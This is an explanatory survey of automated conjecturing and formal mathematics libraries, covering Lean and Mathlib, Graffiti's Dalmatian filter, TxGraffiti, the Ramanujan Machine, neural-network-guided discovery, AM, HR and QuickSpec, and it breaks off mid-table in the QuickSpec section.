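# Automated conjecturing in mathematics and the growth of formal libraries

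## What is a conjecture to a computer, and what is a formal library?

Automated conjecturing is the use of computer programs to propose mathematical statements, rather than to prove statements that people supply. It includes choosing which proposals to keep, which is usually harder than generating them. Such programs date back at least to the 1970s. For most of that time, their output went to human mathematicians, who tried to prove it or discarded it.

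A conjecture, once proved, can now also go into a formal library, a body of definitions and theorems that a computer has checked step by step and that later work can reuse. AI systems have become very good at proving theorems, and some enthusiasts want to formalise all known mathematics. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, sympathise with the aim but warn that a formal proof nobody uses is worth little. If proofs are getting easier to produce, it matters a good deal which statements are proved and whether programs can help find those statements.

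### Definitions, lemmas, theorems and conjectures

A definition fixes what a word means. For example, a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A theorem is a statement with a proof. A lemma also has a proof, but people state it mainly to help prove something else. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone proposes as true before anyone has proved it. Fermat's Last Theorem, despite its name, was a conjecture for more than three centuries.

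The home page of Lean, the software used for most of the work described here, shows how definitions, lemmas and a theorem fit together in a proof that there are infinitely many primes. It defines "prime" and the factorial *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. It then gives lemmas stating that every number above 1 has a prime factor, that *n*! is always positive, and that every number from 1 to *n* divides *n*!. The theorem is that for every *n* there is a prime larger than *n*. The proof uses a prime factor of *n*! + 1. If that prime were *n* or smaller, it would also divide *n*!, and therefore 1, which no prime does.

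All of these statements except the definitions use the keyword "theorem". Calling a result a lemma rather than a theorem is a matter of human emphasis and doesn't affect the checking.

### One statement, with and without a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. It is also a programming language. Leo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Other proof assistants include Isabelle and Rocq, but mathematicians mostly use Lean.

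Here is the lemma about factorials, laid out so that the statement and the proof stand apart:

```
theorem factorial_pos :
    ∀ n, 0 < n !              -- the STATEMENT
  := by
    intro n                   -- the PROOF begins here
    induction n <;> grind [factorial]
```

The statement reads "for every *n*, zero is less than *n* factorial". Everything after `:= by` is the proof. The first command picks an arbitrary *n*. The second splits the problem into two cases, *n* = 0 and the step from one number to the next. It then runs `grind`, an automatic procedure, on both, using the definition of the factorial. In the first case, 0! is 1. In the other, (*n* + 1)! is *n* + 1 times *n*!, a product of two positive numbers.

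Now the same statement without the proof:

```
theorem factorial_pos :
    ∀ n, 0 < n !              -- the same STATEMENT
  := by
    sorry                     -- no proof yet
```

The word `sorry` is a placeholder. Mathlib's *Control flow*, a chapter of the manual for Lean's main library, describes it as a way to keep a half-finished proof syntactically correct, and Lean prints a warning wherever it occurs. `sorry` uses a special axiom, `sorryAx`, from which any statement follows, true or false. To validate a proof, the Lean manual's guide recommends the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on and so reveals a `sorry` even in a lemma many steps back.

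To a computer, a conjecture is typically a complete formal statement without a proof. A program that proposes theorems in Lean has to write the part before `:= by`, and a person or another program can then try to supply the proof. The attempt can usually end in a proof of the statement or a proof of its negation. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test of language models on unsolved conjectures about integer sequences, also allows for a conjecture to be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither proof exists.

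### What Lean checks, and what it leaves open

Before Lean checks a proof, it checks that the statement makes sense. Every expression has a type, such as number, list, function or statement, and type-checking tests whether each part of an expression is given the type it requires. The expression `0 < n !` passes because "less than" compares two numbers. The expression `IsPrime (0 < 1)` fails because `IsPrime` takes a number and `0 < 1` is a statement. Under the rules in Lean's *The Type System*, only expressions that pass have meaning.

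Type-checking rejects meaningless statements, but false ones can still pass. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, gives an example in two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. They say that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Natural numbers in Lean include zero, and the equation holds when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it anyway, though it will never compile a proof of it. Type-checking is therefore a weak test of a computer-generated conjecture. A proof would establish that the formal statement is true, but not that it means what its author intended.

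Commands such as `induction` and `grind` are called tactics, and they can be large, complicated programs. Each tactic produces a fully explicit piece of proof, called a proof term, in a much simpler core language. The term then goes to the kernel, a small program that only checks terms against the rules of the logic. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel still checks whatever a faulty tactic produces.

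Trust in a formal proof rests on the kernel. Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false statement as proved, and de Moura published a postmortem in August 2026. But because the kernel is small, other people can write their own. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that users can extract proof terms and verify them without trusting the elaborate software that produced them. In the Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"*, several separate checkers accept a 112-million-line export of the whole of Mathlib, the fastest in 63 seconds.

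Several studies of automated conjecturing use the tactic aesop, short for Automated Extensible Search for Obvious Proofs, to decide whether a statement is trivial. If aesop can prove the statement by itself, the researchers count it as too easy. Limperg and From (*Aesop*, 2023) built the tactic to spare users the tedium of proving obvious facts, such as that *n* × 2 is even or that the list [*z*, *y*, *x*] is a rearrangement of [*x*, *y*, *z*].

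Aesop uses a set of rules, many of them lemmas that people have tagged for it. It first simplifies the goal, then applies a rule that either proves the goal or replaces it with smaller ones, which it works on in the same way. Some rules are safe, meaning that they never turn a provable goal into an unprovable one, so Aesop applies them immediately and does not backtrack. Users assign each of the other rules a rough probability of success. A goal reached through two 50% rules has a priority of 25%, and Aesop always works next on the goal with the highest priority.

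This is a usable but crude test of triviality, because the result depends on which lemmas people have tagged and because aesop does not start an induction by itself. Limperg explains that deliberate choice in *Aesop*, the tactic's online documentation. One example there is that joining three lists gives the same result however they are bracketed, which hardly anyone would call a deep fact. Aesop can prove it only after the user writes `induction`.

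### Mathlib

Mathlib is the main community library for Lean. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl created it in 2017 by splitting parts of Lean's core library into a separate mathematical library. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, someone whose proof needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about vectors, can cite it from the library instead of proving it again. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics.

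Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, of whom 28 are maintainers who can accept new material. According to the Lean Community's *Mathlib's values*, the maintainers commit to looking after accepted code indefinitely, repairing it whenever Lean or the rest of the library changes. Every extra lemma, even a true one, therefore adds to their maintenance work.

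Mathlib is hard to maintain because its parts depend on one another. Each file begins by importing others, whose contents it can then use. Each named item in the library, such as a definition or theorem, is called a declaration. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, mapped the library as it stood on 2 February 2026 and found 308,129 declarations in 7,563 files, with 8.4 million dependencies between declarations. The longest chain of files, each needing the one before, contains more than 150. Authors use a median of only 1.6% of what their imports make available. Lean inserts about three quarters of the dependencies automatically, so they don't appear in the text that people wrote. Changing a basic definition can therefore break proofs in distant parts of the library. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Growing Mathlib*, describe the tools the team has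 built to manage this, including a system for retiring old names gradually and programs that flag common mistakes so that reviewers don't have to.

Counts of the library's size vary somewhat. The latest overall figures, from Hales in October 2026, are nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines. Rothgang counted a similar 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August, but cautions that Lean generated many of these automatically. Both totals come to 400,000 declarations or more, well above the February figure. Growth can't explain much of that gap, since Ullrich (2026) counted 8,312 files in September, only about a tenth more than in February. The declaration counts probably include different things.

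Line counts need similar care. In *2 million*, van Doorn (2025) announced that Mathlib had passed two million lines on 28 October 2025, but Julian Berman found in the same discussion that only about 1.25 million of them were code, and the rest were comments or blank. Mathlib probably grew by about a quarter in lines over the following year.

### Why true statements are cheap

A program could easily add to these totals by stating the sum of every pair of numbers below a million, such as 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. That would give a trillion true, precise statements, all with proofs that the kernel accepts.

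A program can also go beyond arithmetic and generate variants of any known theorem. From 0 < *n*! it can derive 0 < *n*! + 7, or 0 < (*n* + 1)!, or the claim that 0 < *n*! whenever *n* is even. It can join two unrelated theorems with "and", or weaken a theorem by adding "or" and an unrelated false statement. Each result may be new in the sense that no library contains it, but none would be a useful addition.

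Discarding every statement that is easy to prove would also discard useful ones. The lemma 0 < *n*! is very easy, but the proof about primes uses it to show that *n*! + 1 is greater than 1 and so has a prime factor. The statement 0 < *n*! + 7 is equally easy and has no such use. Nothing in the two statements themselves shows this difference. Difficulty is still some guide to which theorems matter. In *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), a language model trained to write proofs solved 38% of randomly chosen library theorems within 32 attempts, and 8% of those that people had singled out as notable. But a program can generate worthless statements that are hard to prove as easily as it generates simple ones, for instance by making claims about a remote digit of π.

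The number of times a result is used is also an imperfect guide to its importance. Li and colleagues found that the second most cited item in Mathlib, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that a thing equals itself, while the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classic of number theory, is not among the top hundred. Even a flawless proof checker only establishes whether a result has been proved, not whether it is important. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) makes the same distinction in its theoretical model of machine-generated mathematics, where output can be valid but worthless.

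### Three ways for a library to grow

How much this problem of choice matters depends on where the new material comes from.

Most of what people add to formal libraries is published mathematics. Somebody has already decided that the theorem was worth stating, and the remaining work is to translate it and fill in the proof. That work used to be very slow. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, estimates that the proof took about 20 work-years. Autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematical writing into formal language by machine, has made the work much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. A machine doing this kind of work doesn't need to choose the main statement, though it does choose many intermediate ones.

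Folklore lemmas, by contrast, are small facts that experts use without comment, so there may be no written version to translate. Rothgang remarks that every field has folklore results and gaps in the literature that only its experts know about. Formalisers often notice such a lemma because a larger proof gets stuck without it. The project to formalise Carleson's theorem, a hard result about when Fourier series converge, produced 35,000 to 40,000 lines of new Lean code, including many basics of harmonic analysis that the proof needed and that were suitable for Mathlib. To write folklore down before a proof needs it, somebody has to guess which facts will be useful, and if the aim is to do this in bulk, a program will probably have to do the guessing.

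A prover can seek new mathematics by working through questions that people have already posed, as *OEIS Open* does. Even there, a machine helped choose the questions. *OEIS Open* started with 2,649 open conjectures and used Google's Gemini model to pick 500 that were non-trivial and mathematically interesting. A program that goes beyond existing questions has to propose statements as well as prove them.

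## How does a program guess formulas from examples?

A program can propose statements without using proofs, by looking for patterns in a table. Each row describes one object, such as a graph, which is a set of points called vertices with edges joining some pairs of them. Each column holds an invariant, a number attached to the object, such as how many vertices it has. The program searches for a formula that relates the columns and holds in every row. It then proposes the formula for all objects of that kind, including the infinitely many not in the table.

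### Graffiti

Early programs of this kind produced far too many statements. Hao Wang wrote one in the late 1950s that generated statements of logic. It printed so many in a few hours that Wang did not try to analyse them (Larson and Van Cleemput, *Automated Conjecturing I*, 2015).

Siemion Fajtlowicz, a mathematician at the University of Houston, ran into the same problem with Graffiti, a program he wrote in the mid-1980s. DeLaVina, who helped develop it as his student, describes the program in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*. Graffiti used invariants supplied by people, unlike the programs AM and HR, which also construct new concepts. Its formulas had three shapes, *I* ≤ *J*, *I* ≤ *J* + *K* and *I* + *J* ≤ *K* + *L*, where each letter stood for an invariant or the number 1. Memory limited the table to about 200 graphs, and Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 at a time.

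More than half of the program's code was for deleting true but dull formulas. If the list already contained *I* ≤ *J* and *J* ≤ *K*, one rule deleted *I* ≤ *K*. Another deleted a claim about graphs without triangles if the same claim held for every graph in the table. A third rule favoured formulas that linked unrelated ideas. It measured how far apart two invariants were in a family tree of definitions. Fajtlowicz still had to choose by hand which conjectures to announce, and said he held many back because he could not estimate their value.

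Two of the best-known conjectures from this period give lower bounds for the independence number, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. This number is very hard to compute for large graphs, so bounds that are easier to compute are useful. Fan Chung proved Graffiti's conjecture that the independence number of a connected graph is at least the average distance between two vertices, counted in edges. Paul Erdős, Michael Saks and Vera Sós proved its conjecture that the independence number is also at least the radius, the distance from the most central vertex to the vertex farthest from it. By DeLaVina's count, Graffiti's conjectures inspired about eighty papers and parts of five doctoral theses.

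### The Dalmatian rule

In the early 1990s Fajtlowicz introduced a much stricter filter, which he called the Dalmatian heuristic. Larson and Van Cleemput later reimplemented it and restated it as two tests. Suppose the program wants upper bounds for an invariant α and has already accepted the bounds *u*₁, …, *u*ᵣ. It accepts a new bound *u* only if

- α(*O*) ≤ *u*(*O*) for every stored object *O*, and
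- *u*(*O*) is smaller than all of *u*₁(*O*), …, *u*ᵣ(*O*) for at least one stored object *O*.

After accepting a bound, the program deletes any older one that is no longer the best on any object.

This example applies the rule to four small graphs, with the independence number as α. The invariants are the number of vertices *n*, the matching number *m* (the largest number of edges that share no endpoints) and the minimum degree *d* (the fewest neighbours any vertex has).

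| | Triangle | 4-vertex path | 5-cycle | 3-leaf star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| *m* | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| *d* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Independence number** | **1** | **2** | **2** | **3** |
| Candidate *n*/2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Candidate *n* − 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Candidate *n* − *m* | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Candidate *n* − *d* | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The candidate *n*/2 fails on the star, where it gives 2 and the true value is 3. The program accepts *n* − 1, which holds in every example and has no other accepted formula to be compared with yet. Next, *n* − *m* improves the bound on the path from 3 to 2 and on the cycle from 4 to 3. Since *n* − 1 never gives a better bound than *n* − *m*, the program deletes it. Finally, *n* − *d* improves the bound on the triangle from 2 to 1, and the program keeps both *n* − *m* and *n* − *d*.

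Both surviving bounds are theorems. An independent set contains at most one end of each of the *m* edges in a matching, so it leaves out at least *m* vertices. It also leaves out all the neighbours of any vertex it contains, so it leaves out at least *d* vertices.

The program can never hold more conjectures than objects, because each conjecture has to be the single best bound for some object. The natural point to stop is when every object has a bound that gives its exact value. That hasn't happened here, since the best bound for the 5-cycle is 3 and the true value is 2.

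Suppose the search then reaches *n* − *m* − *d* + 1. This formula gives 1, 2, 2 and 3, the exact independence numbers of the four graphs, so the program accepts it, deletes both theorems and stops. But the formula is false for the graph with four vertices and every possible edge. There, *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and *d* is 3, so the formula gives 0, while the independence number is 1. Once somebody adds that graph to the table, the formula fails the truth test and the two theorems can return.

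Fajtlowicz's principle was to "make the strongest conjecture for which no counterexample is known", and a stronger conjecture is easier to refute. The experiments that Larson and Van Cleemput summarised in 2017 often produced conjectures that were refuted. They asked their program for upper bounds on the domination number, the size of the smallest set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it. The program added counterexamples automatically and soon had four graphs and one conjecture, that the domination number is at most the matching number. This bound was exact for all four graphs and already known. With the matching number removed from the table, the program proposed three more bounds. Two were known to be true, and Ryan Pepper refuted the other with a graph of 24 vertices. After they added Pepper's graph, the program made 14 conjectures, and the graph theorist Stephen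 Hedetniemi found counterexamples to four. He also pointed out that another failed for graphs with one or two vertices, which the search had left out, and was trivially true for all larger graphs.

To stop such a program from rediscovering textbook results, Larson and Van Cleemput followed a suggestion from the number theorist Barry Mazur and put known theorems into the list of accepted bounds at the start. A new conjecture then has to beat every listed theorem on at least one object, so those theorems cannot already imply it. The improvement may still be tiny or unimportant. But one of their conjectures about whole numbers implies Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They also used the program to find and prove a new theorem about the game Chomp.

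### TxGraffiti, Gambit and Graffiti3

Larson and Van Cleemput's program builds formulas one at a time and tests each. TxGraffiti, which Randy Davila has developed since 2017, calculates the best coefficients directly. To bound α in terms of another invariant *f*, it looks for numbers *p* and *q* such that α ≤ *pf* + *q* on every graph in the table. *The Optimist* (2024) describes this as a linear optimisation problem, in which the program minimises the sum of the gaps between the bound and the true value over all the graphs.

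The same four graphs can illustrate this too. Let *f* be the edge-cover number, the fewest edges needed to touch every vertex. It is 2 for the triangle and the path, and 3 for the cycle and the star. The total slack is 10*p* + 4*q* − 8. The triangle and path together give the constraint 2*p* + *q* ≥ 2, and the cycle and star give 3*p* + *q* ≥ 3. The slack is smallest at *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, which gives the conjecture that the independence number is at most the edge-cover number. This is true for every graph without isolated vertices, and it is the earlier bound *n* − *m* in another form, because the edge-cover number of such a graph equals *n* − *m*.

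TxGraffiti ranks its conjectures by touch number, the number of graphs on which the two sides are equal. The edge-cover bound has a touch number of 2, for the path and the star. If *f* is the matching number instead, the program finds α ≤ 4 − *m*. This also has a total slack of 2, but equality holds on three graphs, so it ranks higher. Yet it fails on a path with six vertices, where the bound is 1 and α is 3. It touches three graphs because a line with two adjustable numbers can usually be made to touch two points, and the path and the cycle have the same *m* and α, so they are one point counted twice. A high touch number is good evidence only when the table is large and varied. TxGraffiti's standard collection has 337 graphs.

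The final filter is a version of the Dalmatian rule. According to *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023), the program keeps a new inequality only if it holds with equality for some object where no stored inequality does. This is a little stricter than Larson and Van Cleemput's test. Improving the bound for the 5-cycle from 4 to 3 would pass their test but fail this one, because the true value is 2.

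TxGraffiti also tries its formulas on restricted classes of graphs, which often gives better results than looking for a bound that always holds. For example, it conjectured that in a regular graph, where every vertex has the same number *r* of neighbours, the independence number is at most the matching number (provided *r* is at least 1). This can fail without regularity, as it does for the star. The conjecture is true because every vertex in an independent set has *r* neighbours outside the set, and no outside vertex has more than *r* neighbours in it. A classical theorem of Philip Hall then implies that each vertex in the set can be paired with a different neighbour outside it, and those pairs form a matching.

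*Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021) covers conjectures of this kind about independence, domination and matchings. Davila and Michael Henning published other papers that grew out of the program between 2019 and 2021, and *In Reverie Together* (2025) reviews the program's first decade. Most of this work is in a fairly small part of graph theory, where the invariants are easy to tabulate and researchers already want bounds.

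These systems need someone to choose the invariant to bound, and perhaps the class of graphs. In 2025 *Gambit* automated that choice. The program selects promising quantities and hypotheses from a dataset, then runs the optimisation and the filters. In tests on graphs and on Calabi–Yau varieties, a family of geometric spaces that also appear in string theory, it found both known relations and apparently new ones. People still supply the dataset, so they decide in advance which quantities might be worth relating.

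Davila's *Graffiti3* (2026) lets a language model suggest new columns for the table, calculated from the existing ones. The program checks each resulting conjecture against every row, so a bad suggestion can waste time but cannot make the program output a formula that fails on the stored data. Davila proved two of the conjectures produced this way, both of which characterise the squarefree integers (those not divisible by any square greater than 1).

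### The Ramanujan Machine

The number π is a single object, so there is no table of examples to fit. But a computer can calculate as many of its digits as anyone wants, and a proposed formula has to match them all. Raayoni, Gottlieb and colleagues (2019), in *The Ramanujan Machine*, used this to search for continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction. One of the program's discoveries was

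```
e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − 4/(8 − …))))
```

where *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.71828. Cutting the expression off after each successive step gives a series of approximations:

| Cut off after | Fraction | Decimal value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00000 |
| 5 | 19/5 | 3.80000 |
| 6 | 53/14 | 3.78571 |
| 7 | 685/181 | 3.78453 |
| 8 | 632/167 | 3.78443 |

The left side is 3.78442 to five decimals, so the two sides already nearly agree.

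To find such formulas, the program lists many continued fractions whose entries follow simple polynomials. In this one, the whole numbers are *n* + 4 and the numerators are −*n*. The program calculates each fraction to about ten digits and stores the results in a hash table, which allows very fast lookup. Then it lists simple expressions in *e*, such as *e*/(*e* − 2), and looks up each value in the table. With a million expressions on each side, this takes about two million steps, whereas comparing every pair would take a trillion.

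A trillion pairs will include some that agree to ten digits by accident. If the values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about a hundred would. The program therefore recalculates every match to higher precision, which eliminates the accidents. Raayoni and colleagues tested their conjectures to as many as 2,000 digits.

Mathematicians soon proved many of the formulas, including the one above. *A Note on the Ramanujan Machine* (2022) showed that many of the listed relations come from one algebraic observation, which can generate infinitely many more. This supports critics who thought the results were less novel than they looked. Selsam (2021) pointed out the project to other users in *Ramanujan Machine*, a thread in the Lean community's chat. Johan Commelin replied that its authors had caused resentment by overhyping their results, and linked to a mathematician's blog post that called the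 project an intellectual fraud.

Zeilberger (2021), in *Opinion 180*, defended it as experimental mathematics at its best. He answered the complaint that everything followed from Gauss and Euler by telling a joke about a man whose dog plays chess. The man denies that the dog is a genius, because he beats it most of the time. This is a fair point about automation, but it doesn't show that any particular formula is deep. George Andrews, an expert on Ramanujan's work, found some of the results amazing and hard to prove, but not of Ramanujan's calibre.

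Proofs have continued to appear. In January 2026, *A Rigorous Proof of a Ramanujan Machine Identity for -π/4* (2026) proved one formula. A month later, *Analytic Proof of a Quartic Continued Fraction Identity for 8/π²* (2026) proved a formula for a constant from the original list of unproved conjectures.

The group behind the Ramanujan Machine has also tried to organise formulas. *From Euler to AI* (2025) collected formulas for π from 140 papers and used a program to prove connections between them. In 137 of the papers, at least one formula was connected to others. Half of the papers contained a formula that belonged to one common structure, a conservative matrix field, in which different paths through a three-dimensional grid give different formulas for π. This structure includes classical formulas by Euler, Gauss and Brouncker as well as modern ones. Organising formulas this way seems more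 valuable than listing more identities, because it explains why there are so many and which of them are equivalent.

Searching such structures produced most of the problems in *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI* (2026), which the group published that July. The group had proved eight of the formulas but had not released the proofs, and nobody had proved the other two. One expresses π + *e* as the limit of a sequence of fractions. When the challenge opened, widely used language models could not solve any of the problems from a single prompt. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that many of those who entered over the following weeks solved some of them. The organisers preferred formal proofs to proofs in ordinary language.

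### Machine learning as a guide

Some relations are too complicated to find by searching through simple formulas. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Alex Davies, Petar Veličković and colleagues used neural networks to help mathematicians find out which quantities were related. If a network can predict one invariant from others much better than chance, they are probably related. The researchers then measured how strongly each input affected the prediction, to see which inputs to examine.

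In knot theory, researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number that comes from algebra, from invariants that describe the geometry of the space around the knot. The network predicted the signature well, and its accuracy depended mostly on three of the geometric invariants. The mathematicians combined these three into a new invariant, the natural slope, and conjectured that it differs from twice the signature by at most a constant multiple of the volume of the space around the knot, plus another constant. They then found counterexamples. The version they eventually proved has an extra factor, which allows a larger difference when the space around the knot has very narrow parts.

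The work in representation theory concerned Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which are attached to pairs of permutations. An old conjecture states that each polynomial depends only on the shape of a certain graph. A network learned to predict the polynomials from the graphs, and the parts of each graph that most influenced its predictions suggested a way to split the graph into simpler pieces. The mathematicians used this split to prove a new formula for the polynomials. They also conjectured a more general formula that would imply the old conjecture, and checked it on about three million graphs.

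In both cases, the network showed that a pattern existed and roughly where, but people had to invent the right definition and state the conjecture.

### Does agreement on examples prove anything?

One objection to all these methods is that no finite number of examples can prove a statement about infinitely many objects. For example, the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate for the number of primes below *x*, is too high for every large *x* anyone has tested directly, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. Decimals can also mislead, since the number *e* raised to the power π√163 is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not one.

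The people who build these programs accept the point. Raayoni and colleagues write that numerical accuracy does not replace a formal proof, and *Graffiti3* treats every conjecture as provisional until it survives a targeted search for counterexamples or someone proves it. They argue that examples can show which statements are worth trying to prove, and that a counterexample improves the next round of conjectures.

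A match is weaker evidence the more freedom the program had to fit the data. Suppose the Ramanujan Machine tries a billion formulas and one agrees with a constant to 50 digits. Picking the best of a billion might account for about nine of those digits, leaving about 41 unexplained. Raayoni and colleagues put the probability of such a match by chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰. That calculation assumes the digits of unrelated formulas are random, but the margin is very large.

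Nothing similar is available for graphs. Small graphs are not a random sample of all graphs, and a conjecture may fail only on large ones with an unusual structure. The best check is to search for counterexamples, which Pastorek (2026) did on a large scale in *AutoGraphForge*. His system uses *Graffiti3* to make conjectures from a small table of graphs, then tests them on 348,207 others. These include every connected graph with two to nine vertices and many unusual families that graph theorists have collected. The system also generates random graphs and runs several search algorithms. It adds any counterexample to the table before the next round.

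In a trial run, the system refuted 1,249 of 3,959 conjectures, nearly a third, although all had held on a table of 1,554 graphs. Most of the counterexamples came from the collection of graphs, and the search algorithms found only six. The main run split the invariants among five separate jobs, each of which continued until it found no more counterexamples. Together they ended with 8,281 surviving conjectures, but 1,413 failed on graphs that another job had found. Removing duplicates left 6,522.

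The conjectures that survived were not always new either. Pastorek had built a filter that removes 559 known relations and anything that follows from them by simple linear combination. He then examined the 100 survivors with the highest touch numbers. The filter recognised 49 as known results, two followed from stronger survivors and one had a pointless hypothesis. The other 48 were not known to be either trivial or false. The figure of 49 is hard to reconcile with the 33 rediscoveries Pastorek reports for the whole run, though perhaps he used different versions. One of the rediscoveries was Graffiti's old bound on the radius.

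Pastorek proved two of the new conjectures by hand. Both compare a graph's edge-cover number with its annihilation number, which is the largest *k* such that the *k* smallest degrees add up to no more than the number of edges. In a bipartite graph, whose vertices split into two groups with edges only between the groups, the edge-cover number is at most the annihilation number. In a regular graph, it is at least the annihilation number. Both proofs take only a few lines, and Pastorek does not call either result deep.

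Because the conjectures are precise relations between named invariants, a simple program can translate them into Lean, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Pastorek has connected two language models that write proofs, but so far he has tried them only on trivial inequalities, such as the minimum degree being at most the maximum. He expects the real conjectures to be much harder to prove, partly because many of the invariants are missing from Mathlib and he had to define them himself.

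## How does a program build concepts and explore a theory?

In almost all the programs described so far, people choose the quantities that a conjecture can mention. A mathematician starting a new subject also has to define its basic notions and find the simple facts that connect them. Some programs try to build new concepts from old ones. Others take a set of definitions and search systematically for statements about them, an approach researchers call theory exploration.

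### AM

Douglas Lenat wrote AM, short for Automated Mathematician, in the mid-1970s. It started from elementary notions such as sets, operations and equality, and represented concepts as short programs in the language Lisp. For example, it represented equality of numbers as a program that tested whether two lists had the same length, and multiplication as a program that turned two lists into one whose length was the product of theirs.

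AM worked from an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalising it. It repeatedly attempted the task with the highest priority. Hundreds of rules of thumb, called heuristics, proposed tasks and scored the results for interest. One useful rule is to look at extreme cases. For the divisors of a number, this leads to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two.

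AM reached the natural numbers, multiplication and factors through steps like these. It also arrived at the statement that every number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes and, by Lenat's account, at Goldbach's conjecture. Mathematicians had known both for centuries, and AM did not try to prove them.

The results impressed many people, but it was hard to tell what had produced them. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, argued that the published account did not match the program. Lenat had described a very simple control loop and a large set of separate rules, but some of the rules were mixed into the control code. Others relied on terms that Lenat never defined, such as a rule that applied when two expressions were "structurally similar". Another rule raised the priority of any concept the user had recently mentioned, so some of the guidance could come from the user. Ritchie and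 Hanna thought that much of the discovery might have been due to unexplained procedures. Lenat conceded that the write-up was somewhat sloppy but thought he could answer most of the detailed complaints.

AM also eventually stopped making discoveries. In *EURISKO*, an account of the program's successor, Lenat attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics. AM could open up a new field but had no heuristics designed for it. EURISKO was meant to fix this by treating heuristics as another subject to explore.

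Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, also argued that any system that generates enough short Lisp programs will generate some that an observer can interpret as sophisticated mathematics. They found this property of Lisp interesting in itself, but it suggests that some of the results people had credited to the rules came from the choice of language. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

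### HR

Simon Colton's program HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, forms concepts more explicitly. It stores each concept as a definition with a table of examples. A production rule then turns one or two existing concepts into a new one.

Suppose the starting concept is "*d* is a divisor of *n*", with examples for *n* up to 10. One production rule counts. It turns the list of divisors in the second row of this table into the number of divisors in the third:

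| *n* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisors | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 1, 7 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 3, 9 | 1, 2, 5, 10 |
| Number of divisors | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Another rule fixes a value and keeps the objects that have it. Keeping the numbers with exactly 2 divisors gives 2, 3, 5 and 7, so the program has gone from divisors to prime numbers by applying two rules.

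HR makes conjectures from the same tables. If a new concept has exactly the same examples as an old one, the program conjectures that they are equivalent. If every example of one concept is also an example of the other, it conjectures that the first implies the second. If a concept has no examples in the tables, HR conjectures that none exist.

In the table above, the numbers with an odd number of divisors are 1, 4 and 9, which are also the square numbers. This suggests the conjecture that a number has an odd number of divisors exactly when it is a square. The conjecture is true, because the divisors of *n* come in pairs, *d* and *n*/*d*, and a divisor is paired with itself only when *n* = *d*². The numbers with exactly three divisors are 4 and 9, which are also the only squares between 2 and 10. But the conjecture that these two concepts are equivalent for all numbers above 1 fails at 16,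 which is a square with five divisors.

HR could also start from axioms, using a model finder to construct small examples that satisfy them. In the doctoral thesis *Theory Exploration*, Einarsdóttir (2025) notes that HR discovered interesting number sequences that nobody had defined before. HR could apply its production rules to each new concept, so it also needed measures of interest to choose which concepts to develop.

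### QuickSpec

QuickSpec's user supplies the concepts as a list of functions, and the program looks for equations between expressions built from them. Smallbone, Johansson and colleagues designed it to help people understand programs written in Haskell (*Quick Specifications for the Busy Programmer*, 2017), but the functions can just as well come from mathematics.

An expression built from functions and variables is a term, and its size is the number of symbols in it. For example, `rev (xs ++ ys)` has size 4. Here `rev` reverses a list, `++` joins two lists, and `xs` and `ys` stand for any lists. QuickSpec keeps a collection of terms that it believes are all different, and works as follows:

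1. Take the next term, going from small to large.
2. Simplify it using the equations found so far. If this gives a term already in the collection, discard it.
3. Otherwise, calculate its value on random inputs. If it differs from every term in the collection, add it.
4. If it agrees with one of them and further random tests don't separate the two, print an equation.

The next table shows some of the terms for reversal and joining, with their values when `xs` is the list of letters ab, `ys` is c and `zs` is de.

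| Term | Size | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `xs` | 1 | ab | Kept |
| `rev xs` | 2 | ba | Kept |
| `xs ++ ys` | 3 | abc | Kept |
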